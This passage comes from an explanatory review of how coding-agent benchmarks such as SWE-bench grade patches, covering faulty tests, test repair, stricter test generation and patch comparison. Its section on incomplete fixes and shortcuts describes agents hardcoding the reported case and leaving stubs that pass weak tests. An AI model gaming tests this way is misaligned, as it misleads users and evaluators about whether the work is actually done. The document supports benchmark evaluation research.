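| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 entries solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries solved. A sample chosen for difficulty, like OpenAI's, will therefore contain a high share of strict tests.

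These figures do not show that the rejected patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, and had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests. The model could, for example, replace a check for an exact error message with one for the error type. Each loosened version still had to fail on the unfixed code and accept both the human fix and the patches that had passed before.

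Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

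If all 1,331 patches counted as correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. The first and last entries were originally only 43 tasks apart, so even modest differences in the gains reorder the list. An agent built on GPT-5.2 would gain the most tasks and move from joint 23rd to joint 14th.

Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. The same model was also one of the two judges and edited the tests, so the experiment does not fully confirm the judges' verdicts. Even so, the difference between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the flagged tests were rejecting correct fixes.

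### Repairs and what they cost

Dan and colleagues prefer to correct the description rather than change the tests, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Under their rule, the description must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the human fix achieves it. In one Pro task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported `Sample.app`, following an instruction to leave names unchanged, but the test expected `Sample`. With a revised description that specifies removing the `.app` ending, five systems solved the task, which no tested system had solved before.

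A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, checked each rewritten description by writing a solution from it alone. The team released the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is close to the one Aggarwal and Hu describe, but it uses one real developer instead of several imagined ones. It also takes a lot of engineers' time. The 23 engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks spent 404 hours on them. Aggarwal and Hu paid $94 in model fees to judge every task in their study, but that covered only finding one type of fault, not repairing it.

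A fuller description can also give the solution away. One Pro description specified the function and the block of code to change, until Dan and colleagues replaced it with a statement of the required behaviour. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes revealing as little as possible. Its method compares the developers' code with their tests and discloses only the new names that the code defines and the tests use, along with their location and, for functions, their inputs. For a task in the automation tool Ansible, the agent gets the name of a new function, its file and its two inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also includes the command to run and the error to raise.

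With this method, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of 131 Pro tasks when given an average of 1.2 names per task. With broader selections of 4.8 to 17.2 names, it solved 92 to 95. The model had one attempt at each task, so the small difference could be chance. Such short hints would make up for the missing name in pylint-4551, but not for the whole repairs that the description of sympy-18199 leaves out.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has a model write each description without seeing the human fix, using the hidden tests as the only source of truth. This should keep the description and the tests in agreement, but any mistake in a test then becomes part of the instructions. The first drafts were also unreliable, and a later review rewrote 22.7% of them. As with the descriptions in Pro, the agent does not have to interpret a short complaint.

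Removing faulty tasks avoids these problems but makes the benchmark easier. Removing every task that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged would leave Verified with only 19 of its 45 longest tasks. The revised Pro has 642 tasks after 89 removals, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. Dan and colleagues had to select a separate set of 51 hard tasks to widen the gaps between systems' scores, and even that set does not separate the best four. Some of this success may come from memory, since the public fixes are older than the models.

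Editing the tests can make them too loose or too strict. For pylint-4661, the loosened test accepts the location from the issue, but it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody asked for. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a project that added stricter tests to Verified to catch wrong fixes. The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the human fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. *SWE-ABS* reports this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests, which is different from the share of correct patches that those tests would reject.

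OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, as the makers of FrontierCode and DeepSWE have done to different degrees. The task writer can make the description and the tests match, but each task takes expert time, and an invented bug is weaker evidence about the problems that users actually report. The task writer also knows the intended solution while writing the tests, just as the original developers did, so someone else still has to try the task without seeing that solution.

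## Wrong fixes that the tests accept

A developer's test usually repeats the case from the bug report, perhaps with one or two variations. A patch that handles those cases and gets others wrong still counts as a success.

### What the tests leave out

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, planted small errors in the human fixes of SWE-bench Verified to find out whether the tests would catch them. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered fix passed every test. They examined 77 of these tasks by hand and found four kinds of gap:

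| What the tests leave out | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | 56% | The test tries one security setting for a database connection and skips the rest. |
| Other paths through the changed code | 19% | The test covers a custom version of a function but not the default. |
| Deeper properties of the result | 17% | The test checks what a page of results contains, but not that it is a proper `Page` object. |
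| The surrounding system | 8% | The test assumes that no database password is already set. |

Li and colleagues wrote stricter tests and studied 66 agent patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. For 36 of them, the new tests used more revealing inputs. In one task from the scikit-learn library, the original inputs gave the same answer whether the program rounded a number or cut off its decimals.

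Another 27 patches failed only when the tests followed the data through several functions. The task django-11276 changes the output of `escape()`, which converts special characters into codes that are safe in a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, takes that output and has to undo the conversion before it processes web addresses. The human fix updates both functions. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still expected the old codes. The patch passed because the developers' tests check only `escape()`.

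### Incomplete fixes and shortcuts

The `round` version of `page_count` is an honest mistake. It applies a general rule that happens to be wrong for 21 results. An agent could also have written this:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    if items == 20 and per_page == 10:
        return 2
    return items // per_page + 1
```

This patch corrects only the search in the bug report and leaves the bug in place for 30 or 40 results. Both patches pass both tests and get the same score. An agent that does this on purpose has produced a hacked solution. Agents can also leave a stub, a placeholder with no working code, where a feature should be. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that some agents passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks this way because the tests were weak.

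Most known false passes look more like incomplete work than hacks. *SWE-ABS* classified 100 patches that its stricter tests had rejected, and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The paper attributes these failures to training that rewards models for passing tests. That may be right, but the classification was based on finished patches, and a patch alone rarely shows whether the agent knew its fix was incomplete.

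### The first count by hand

In 2024, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, in *SWE-Bench+*, read 251 patches that had passed the tests of the original SWE-bench. GPT-4 had written them, working through a program called SWE-agent that let it search and edit the project. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the human fix, the issue and its discussion:

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
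| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Weak tests: the fix was incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| Weak tests: the fix was incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| Weak tests: the agent changed other files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct | 91 | 36.3% |

Each patch appears in only one row. The three rows for weak tests total 78 patches (31%). With the 82 leaked solutions (33%), they make up the 160 patches (64%) that Aleithan and colleagues call suspicious. Papers that cite the study can quote any of these percentages, but only the 31% refers to wrong patches that passed. A patch copied from the issue may well fix the bug, although it is weak evidence of the agent's skill. Among the 169 patches without a leaked solution, 46% were wrong but passed.

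The study also gives two corrected scores for the same agent, whose official score was 12.47%. The first, 3.97%, is the 91 correct patches divided by all 2,294 tasks. The second, 5.49%, matches a calculation that subtracts the 160 suspicious patches from the 286 tasks listed as solved in the official results, leaving 126. The logs confirmed only 251 of those 286 tasks, so this calculation counts 35 unconfirmed patches as correct.

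The human review behind Verified did not remove this weakness. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 (22%) of the agent's 112 passing patches on Verified to be incorrect or incomplete, and another 37 had a leaked solution.

Some of these labels are disputable. A patch that edits a different file from the human fix can still be correct, though only nine patches are in that group. The larger limitation is that all the patches came from one early agent, which solved an eighth of the tasks, and stronger agents make different mistakes.

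### UTBoost: adding tests automatically

Reading patches by hand takes a long time and has to start again with every new agent. Extra tests can grade later submissions too. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them, at an average cost of $1.60 per task:

1. The model reads the issue, the developers' test changes and a tree of the project's files, and picks the three files most relevant to a new test.
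2. From an outline of those files, it chooses the functions or classes to work on, and then the exact lines.
3. It reads the code around those lines and writes new tests. UTBoost repeats this step 61 times, mostly with high randomness settings, to get a variety of tests.
4. UTBoost runs the new tests on two copies of the project, one with the human fix and one with an agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, it flags the patch as suspect.
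5. Two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

One task in the plotting library seaborn is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test has gaps in both the *x* and the *y* values. An agent from IBM removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. That works when both lists have the same number of gaps. UTBoost added a test with a gap only in *x*, which the human fix passed and the agent's patch failed.

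Yu and colleagues also found a fault in SWE-bench's parser, the part of the harness that reads each test's name and result from the log. For some Django tests, the name is on one line of the log and a description with the result is on the next. The parser recorded the description as the name, for example "Regression for #9362". A test recorded under the wrong name can drop out of the grading, and an agent's patch can then break that test and still be graded as correct. The repaired parser searches back through the preceding lines until it finds text in the form of a test name. This repair changed the list of graded tests in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks.

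Yu and colleagues applied both corrections to Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark:

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the new tests exposed a gap | 23 | 26 |
| Patches that failed the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Patches that failed after the parser repair | 64 | 79 |
| Patches that lost their pass in total | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

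The totals are smaller than the sums because some patches failed in both ways. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo's lost three, so Amazon's lead of 55.0% to 54.2% became a tie at 53.6%.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as showing that 24% of leaderboard positions are incorrect. The 24% is the share of entries whose rank changed, and small corrections can change many ranks when scores are close. The paper's checklist for benchmark builders recommends having people verify the tests and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

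UTBoost can find a gap in a task's tests only if some agent has already passed the task with a patch that behaves differently from the human fix, so it could not examine the 18% of Verified tasks that no agent had solved. Its tests also caught fewer wrong patches as agents changed. *SWE-ABS* reports that the tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents at the end of 2025.

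### Building tests from deliberately wrong fixes

Two projects from 2026 avoid this dependence on agents by writing the wrong fixes themselves. Li and colleagues alter the human fix in two ways. A program makes small mechanical edits, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and GPT-5-mini writes versions that a slightly careless developer might write. The model's versions got past the tests in 380 tasks, compared with 50 for the mechanical edits.

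For each altered fix that passes, the model writes tests that the human fix should pass and the altered one should fail. The method then rewrites the human fix without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables, and drops any test that the rewritten fix fails. A model also screens out tests that look tied to the developer's way of writing the fix. Of 1,316 new tests, 1,014 remained, covering 211 tasks.

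*SWE-ABS* traces which lines of code influence the human fix or depend on it, and adds tests for those that the existing tests never run. A model then writes wrong fixes that pass, and further tests to catch them. With this adversarial step, the number of tasks in which the new tests caught an agent's patch rose from 198 to 251.

Both projects regraded five of the same agents on Verified:

| Agent | Original score | Tests from Li and colleagues | Tests from *SWE-ABS* |
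|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Li and colleagues rejected 329 (9%) of about 3,850 passing patches from their top ten agents. *SWE-ABS* reports rejecting 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents. The *SWE-ABS* tests may be more thorough, but they may also reject more correct patches.

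A Django task shows how hard it can be to decide whether a patch is wrong. The issue asks developers to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting whose value must be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed. They fail the stricter test, which uses a number as the password, and *SWE-ABS* counts all 25 as wrong. But its summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a competent developer might also have left out the conversion.

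More than a fifth of the *SWE-ABS* rejections come from the 53 tasks whose new tests were at first too strict. Without the new tests for those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15% of the passes.

Li and colleagues read 66 rejected patches and found at most one doubtful rejection. However, their renaming check changes only the form of the human fix, so a test can pass this check and still reject a fix that behaves differently for a good reason.

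The two methods also miss many wrong patches. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on patches from their ten agents, it rejected 129, and only 14 of those were among the 329 that their own tests rejected. Together the two sets of tests rejected 444 patches, or 12% of those that had passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looks for wrong patches with differential tests, which search for inputs that make two patches behave differently.

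Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. The *SWE-ABS* method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-Bench Verified. However, OpenAI's reviewers had named weak tests as the main fault in fewer than 10% of Pro's tasks.

### Can agents write the tests?

All these methods start from the human fix. For a bug that nobody has fixed, an agent has to write tests from the issue alone, and many agents do this to check their own work. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. Its October 2026 benchmark has 619 tasks from Pro, Multilingual and DeepSWE, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect agent-written patches.

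An agent's tests meet the full standard on a task if they fail on the buggy code, pass with the human fix, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. GPT-5.6 Sol did best and managed this on 57 tasks, or 9.2%. With an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, one mistake is enough to fail. The averages for single patches are more informative:

| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
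|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch the most wrong patches in this group but reject half of the correct ones. An agent whose patches were right 80% of the time would score only about 42% on them.

In this benchmark, a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. Lu and colleagues used a language model and a manual review to remove tasks with weak or over-specific tests, but some disputed labels remain. In one task from the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not check the order but required an error when the setting was empty. Neither requirement appears in the issue, so the official tests are no better justified here than the agent's.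 The benchmark also leaves out tasks whose bugs every tested system could reproduce, so the results are worse than they would be on ordinary bugs.

Agents also write tests that check too little. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures this with a laxity rate, the share of deliberately wrong fixes that pass an agent's test but fail the developers' test. One lax test checked only that the program's output differed from the known wrong text, so any other wrong text would pass. Lax tests did not help with repairs either. On 552 tasks where an agent had written one, the share of bugs fixed was 69.5% with or without the test.

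A test can also state a general rule and check it on many inputs. For the search page, the rule is that every result has a place and the last page isn't empty:

```python
@given(integers(1, 1000), integers(1, 100))
def test_pages_fit(items, per_page):
    pages = page_count(items, per_page)
    assert (pages - 1) * per_page < items <= pages * per_page
```

The first line tells the testing software to generate many combinations of result counts and page sizes. The `round` patch fails when a combination leaves a few results over, and the patch written for exactly 20 results fails on most other exact multiples of the page size. The counts start at 1 because the issue doesn't specify how many pages an empty search should have.

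*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) had agents write such property-based tests from bug reports, and rejected 123% more incorrect patches than the best earlier method in the comparison. The agent still has to work out the right rule, and its descriptions of which inputs trigger a bug were correct 85.7% of the time.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

If the error rates of the tests were known, a simple formula would correct the score. Let *p* be the share of attempts that produce a correct patch, *a* the chance that a wrong patch passes, and *b* the chance that a correct patch fails. The observed score *s* consists of the correct patches that pass and the wrong patches that pass:

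$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Solving for *p* gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

With an observed score of 0.80, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, the true rate is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The agent is slightly better than its score, although the tests are twice as likely to pass a wrong patch as to fail a correct one. Most of its patches are correct, so there are more chances for false fails than for false passes. Other error rates give quite different results for the same observed score:

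| *a* | *b* | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Near the values in the example, raising *b* by one percentage point raises the estimate by about one point, while raising *a* by one point lowers it by only 0.2 points. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, the two kinds of error cancel. If *b* is above 0.20, the formula gives a true rate above 100%, so those error rates can't be right for that score.

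To estimate *a*, researchers need a sample of all wrong patches, including those that failed. Most of the studies above checked only patches that had passed, which gives the share of passes that are wrong, and that share can be much smaller than *a*. With the *SWE-ABS* tests, the pass rate of Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so 21% of its passes were wrong. If 62.2% of its patches were correct, 37.8% were wrong, and 16.6 points of those had passed the original tests, so *a* is 16.6 / 37.8, or 0.44. The tests from Li and colleagues give 0.23 for the same agent.

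Both estimates assume that the stricter tests made no mistakes and that every patch that failed the original tests was wrong. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests suggest that many such patches were correct. Measuring *b* requires finding the correct patches among the failures without relying on the original tests, but human reviewers, language models and new tests also make errors.

Rates measured on one agent also may not apply to another, because a strong agent's wrong patches tend to be nearly correct and are more likely to pass than a weak agent's. Running more attempts doesn't help either, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result each time.

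### Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve published error rates for SWE-Bench Pro's tests. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

These figures must be shares of all the attempts reviewed, not *a* and *b*, because they add up to 32.5% and VentureBeat gives an overall error rate of about 32%. If 8.5% of wrong patches passed and 24% of correct patches failed, the overall rate would lie between those two numbers. Using them as *a* and *b* with Pro's record score of 80.3% would also give a true rate of 106%.

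Converting them requires the share of reviewed attempts that passed, which the article doesn't give. If 50% passed, the true rate would be 50 − 8.5 + 24, or 65.5%. Then *a* would be 8.5 / 34.5, or 25%, and *b* would be 24 / 65.5, or 37%.

The roughly 900 attempts also cover only 30 tasks, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts suggests. One over-strict test can fail correct patches from all ten configurations, and about seven tasks with such tests would produce the whole 24%. The rates describe Pro before Scale AI repaired or removed two thirds of its tasks.

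Datacurve has an interest in the result, since it makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. It publishes DeepSWE openly and for free, along with the agents' trajectories, so others can check the work. Using the same method, it found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve writes each test by hand to check what the program does, whatever the design of the fix.

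Work by Lu and colleagues gives the comparison some outside support. They removed tasks with poor tests and tasks that were too easy, which left 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 342 of Pro's 731. They don't report how many tasks each filter removed, so part of that difference may come from Pro having more easy tasks.

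## Comparing the agent's diff with the human diff

Every replayed bug has a known human fix that evaluators can compare with the agent's diff. They can compare which files and functions each patch changes, how large the changes are, how much text the patches share, how similar the code's structure is, and what the patched programs do when they run. Most of these comparisons need little more than the two diffs. Running the programs takes far more work, but it is the only direct way to find out whether the two patches do the same thing.

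The bug in `page_count` shows why appearance is a poor guide. Any of these lines could replace the faulty formula:

```python
return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page   # the human fix
return (items + per_page - 2) // per_page   # wrong for 21 results
return -(-items // per_page)                # same answers as the human fix
```

The version with `- 2` differs from the human fix by one character and passes both tests, but it gives two pages for 21 results, so the last result is lost. The version with two minus signs looks quite different from the human fix but gives the same number of pages for every search.

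### Files and functions

Comparing the files and functions changed in each diff shows whether the agent worked in the same part of the project as the developer. If the agent didn't change a function that the developer changed, its repair may be incomplete. Wang, Pradel and Liu describe such a case in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. In the task matplotlib-22719, the developer stopped an unwanted warning in the function `convert` and also changed the function `update`. One agent changed only `convert`, and its patch passed the tests.

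A common measure of overlap divides the number of files that both patches changed by the number that either changed. If *A* is the set of files the agent changed and *H* the set the developer changed, the overlap is

$$J(A,H)=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A\cup H|}$$

The overlap between the sets of files changed by the agent and the human is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common. Overlap can be calculated the same way for changed lines. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports both figures for 298 patches that an agent wrote for security flaws. The average overlap with the human fix was 0.58 for files but only 0.12 for lines, so the agent often changed the right files but wrote different code.

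A change in an unexpected place can still be correct, because a developer can often fix a wrong value either where the program creates it or where the program uses it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 14,591 blocks of code from agent patches that passed their tests. About 18% of the blocks were outside every function the developer had changed, but roughly 38% of those were necessary for the tests to pass.

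### Size of the change

A patch much smaller than the human fix may have missed part of the problem. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, compared patches from five agents with the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that should take a person one to four hours, the developers changed 116 lines in 2.1 files on average. Agentless, which takes a model through fixed steps, changed 33 lines in 1.1 files. Ceka and colleagues read a sample of its patches and found some that repaired one faulty place but missed others.

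On the easiest tasks, by contrast, the agent OpenHands changed an average of 857 lines where developers changed 20, though a few enormous patches could account for that average. In a less extreme case, astropy-14096, the developer's seven-line fix restores Python's default behaviour, while one agent wrote 53 lines of extra checks and fallbacks.

Line counts can mislead because they treat all lines alike. The human fix leaves out the developer's tests, so an agent that writes tests seems to have made a larger change than the developer even if its repair is the same length. Goel and colleagues studied 6,728 passing patches that 18 recent models wrote for Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. For code alone, without documentation or comments, the ratio was 0.86.

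They also measured how much of each finished patch was necessary by removing one block of changed lines at a time and rerunning the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch counted as unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's.

When Goel and colleagues ran the agents' unneeded blocks on further inputs, 89% of the blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Such a block may be a mistake, or it may handle a case that the tests don't cover.

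Some models leave much more of this code than others. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits on DeepSWE, where the tasks are mostly new features, compared with 21% on Verified.

### Shared text

Comparing the text of two patches is quick and requires no knowledge of the program. One common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Another is the similarity score from Python's standard difflib module, which ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

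These measures are of little use for judging a patch that solves the problem differently from the human fix. In Ceka and colleagues' comparison with the human fixes, passing patches had a median distance of 269 characters for Agentless and 1,582 for OpenHands, both using GPT-4o. Since all of these patches passed, the gap mainly reflects how much code each agent tends to write.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how well difflib predicts the test result. Using 200 agent patches, half of which had passed, they predicted that a patch would pass if its similarity to the human fix was above 0.4. This rule was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose 0.4 because it worked best on these same patches, so the rule would probably do worse on new ones. Text similarity has also been used as a training reward, which encourages a model to write what the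 developer wrote even if another fix would be just as good.

How the two alternative versions of `page_count` compare with the human fix depends on the measure. Each removes the same faulty line as the human fix but adds a different new line. If removed and added lines both count, each version shares one of three lines with the human fix, an overlap of 1/3. By Levenshtein distance, the wrong version is closer to the human fix.

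High similarity is hard to interpret when the fix is only a line or two long, as in about a third of Verified's tasks. If the fix only replaces `<` with `<=`, most competent programmers will write the same patch as the developer. Wang and colleagues found that 15 patches in one group of 133 passing patches were identical to the human fix. Coincidence is less likely when forty lines match, including the variable names and an odd comment, and the agent may have found the fix in the project's history or remembered it from training.

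### Code structure

Comparing structure removes some of the noise in a text comparison. Researchers who study duplicated code use a scale of clones, which Ceka and colleagues applied to patches:

- **Type 1:** the code is the same except for spacing, layout and comments.
- **Type 2:** names, fixed values or data types also differ.
- **Type 3:** the structure is similar, but some statements are added, removed or changed.

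Claude Sonnet 4 classified about 1,500 passing patches, and two people who checked 50 of them mostly agreed with its classifications. Depending on the agent, between 43% and 68% of the patches were not clones of the human fix at all. When Agentless used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of its patches for the easiest tasks were Type 1 or Type 2 clones. The share of these clones fell for every agent as the tasks became harder, as one would expect if harder bugs can be fixed in more ways. The agents used models from 2024, so the exact shares may differ for current models.

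A structural match can show that two patches use the same method even if their names differ, but a small difference in a constant can make one of them wrong. The `- 2` version of `page_count` is wrong even though it is a Type 2 clone of the human fix, while the correct version with two minus signs is at best a Type 3 clone.

Older repair tools also produced correct patches that differed from the developer's fix. In a study cited by *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, this was true of 45 of the 177 patches judged correct, and some of the 45 changed the code in a different place. A rule that accepted only the developer's code would have rejected about a quarter of the 177.

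### Behaviour when the program runs

Two patches are equivalent in behaviour if no valid use of the program can tell them apart. For an agent's patch *a* and a human fix *h*, this means

$$O_a(x)=O_h(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in D$$

where *D* is the set of valid inputs and *O* is everything a user of the code can observe. That includes errors and changes to stored data as well as the returned value. In the task django-11066, for example, the agent's function and the developer's both return nothing. But the agent's version clears a cache for the default database only, while the human fix clears it without that limit. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, give this as a case where comparing returned values would miss the difference.

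No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so evaluators look for a counterexample, an input on which the two patches behave differently. One reproducible counterexample proves that the patches are not equivalent, but a search that finds none may have missed an input that would reveal a difference.

Program repair researchers were comparing generated patches with human fixes before coding agents existed. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) checked 638 patches for Defects4J bugs using automatically generated tests, with the human fix's behavior as the expected result. The tests caught 72% of the patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. They also exposed ten wrong patches that those researchers had labelled correct, and the researchers confirmed all ten mistakes. The false alarm rate was 2.3%.

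### How PatchDiff works

Wang and colleagues wanted to run the same kind of search on projects as large as those in SWE-bench. Ordinary test generators aim to run as much of the code as possible and had trouble even setting up these projects. The tool they built, PatchDiff, looks only for tests that separate one patch from another:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the human fix, since no test could tell them apart.
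2. It traces function calls to find suitable functions to test, called target functions.
3. It gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the relevant code and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. It has faulty tests repaired and runs them again.
5. It drops a test if any of its calls into the project starts at a function other than a target function, because the test then also examines something else.
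6. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. The test stays if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.
7. People inspect a sample of the patches that behaved differently and decide whether they are wrong.

The rule in step 6 removes many flaky tests but not all. A test that randomly fails one run in twenty, whichever patch is in place, would still satisfy the rule about 46% of the time.

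The task sympy-22714 shows what such a test can find. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as soon as a program creates them, and the setting `evaluate(False)` turns this off. A user reported that creating an ordinary point with the setting off failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although no coordinate was imaginary. An agent stopped the false alarm by never raising this error while simplification is off. These two calls separate its patch from the human fix:

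```python
with evaluate(False):
    Point(1, 2)   # should work: this is the reported bug
    Point(1, I)   # should fail: I is the imaginary unit
```

The call with ordinary coordinates works with either patch. The call with an imaginary coordinate correctly raises an error with the human fix, but the agent's patch accepts it. The agent solved the user's problem but also removed a safeguard, and the benchmark's tests did not detect the removal.

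### What PatchDiff found

Wang and colleagues examined all 877 passing patches that three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, wrote for Verified tasks. Before using PatchDiff, they ran each project's complete test suite, including the files that SWE-bench skips. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for spaces at the end of a line, and reran the others to exclude flaky ones.

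| Finding | Patches | Share of 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the full set of developers' tests | 68 | 7.8% |
| Behaved differently from the human fix in PatchDiff's tests | 260 | 29.6% |
| Behaved differently but passed all the developers' tests | 215 | 24.5% |

The 68 failures are the most reliable result because existing tests caught them. For example, in the task django-13279, an agent changed how Django encodes session data, and an older test elsewhere in the project failed because the matching decoding function could no longer read that data. Running every test file would catch such mistakes without a new method, but the runs would take longer.

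The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently and found 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 (5.2%) certainly correct. They could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%), because neither the issue nor the project specified the correct behaviour. Eleven of the wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, like the one for sympy-22714. Six fixed only part of the bug, three made harmful changes unrelated to it, and two contained coding errors, such as catching an exception type that the code never defined.

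In 36 of the 77 cases, the agent and the human made the same change in different ways. In 21, the patches differed because the agent added something, and in 4 because it left something out. The remaining 16 agent patches had no change in common with the human fix. Since additions were more common than omissions, extra code is worth checking even when the main repair looks right.

The paper gives two figures for how much these errors inflate the agents' scores. Its main text arrives at 6.4 percentage points. It assumes that 28.6% of all 260 differing patches are wrong, which makes about 74, and adds 23 patches that failed the full developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged:

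$$260\times\frac{22}{77}+23\approx 97$$

That is about 11% of the 877 passing patches. The three agents scored 58.5% on average, and 11.0% of that is 6.4 points (6.5 without intermediate rounding). The abstract gives 6.2 points, as does the abstract of the version for a 2026 conference, but the paper doesn't show how this number was calculated. The same method would give 6.26 if the sample had 21 wrong patches instead of 22, so the figure may be left over from an earlier count.

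The uncertain patches matter much more than this discrepancy. If all 51 were wrong, the inflation would be about 18 points by the same calculation. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because one researcher assigned them and consulted a second only on doubtful cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an older study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches.

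### Models as judges

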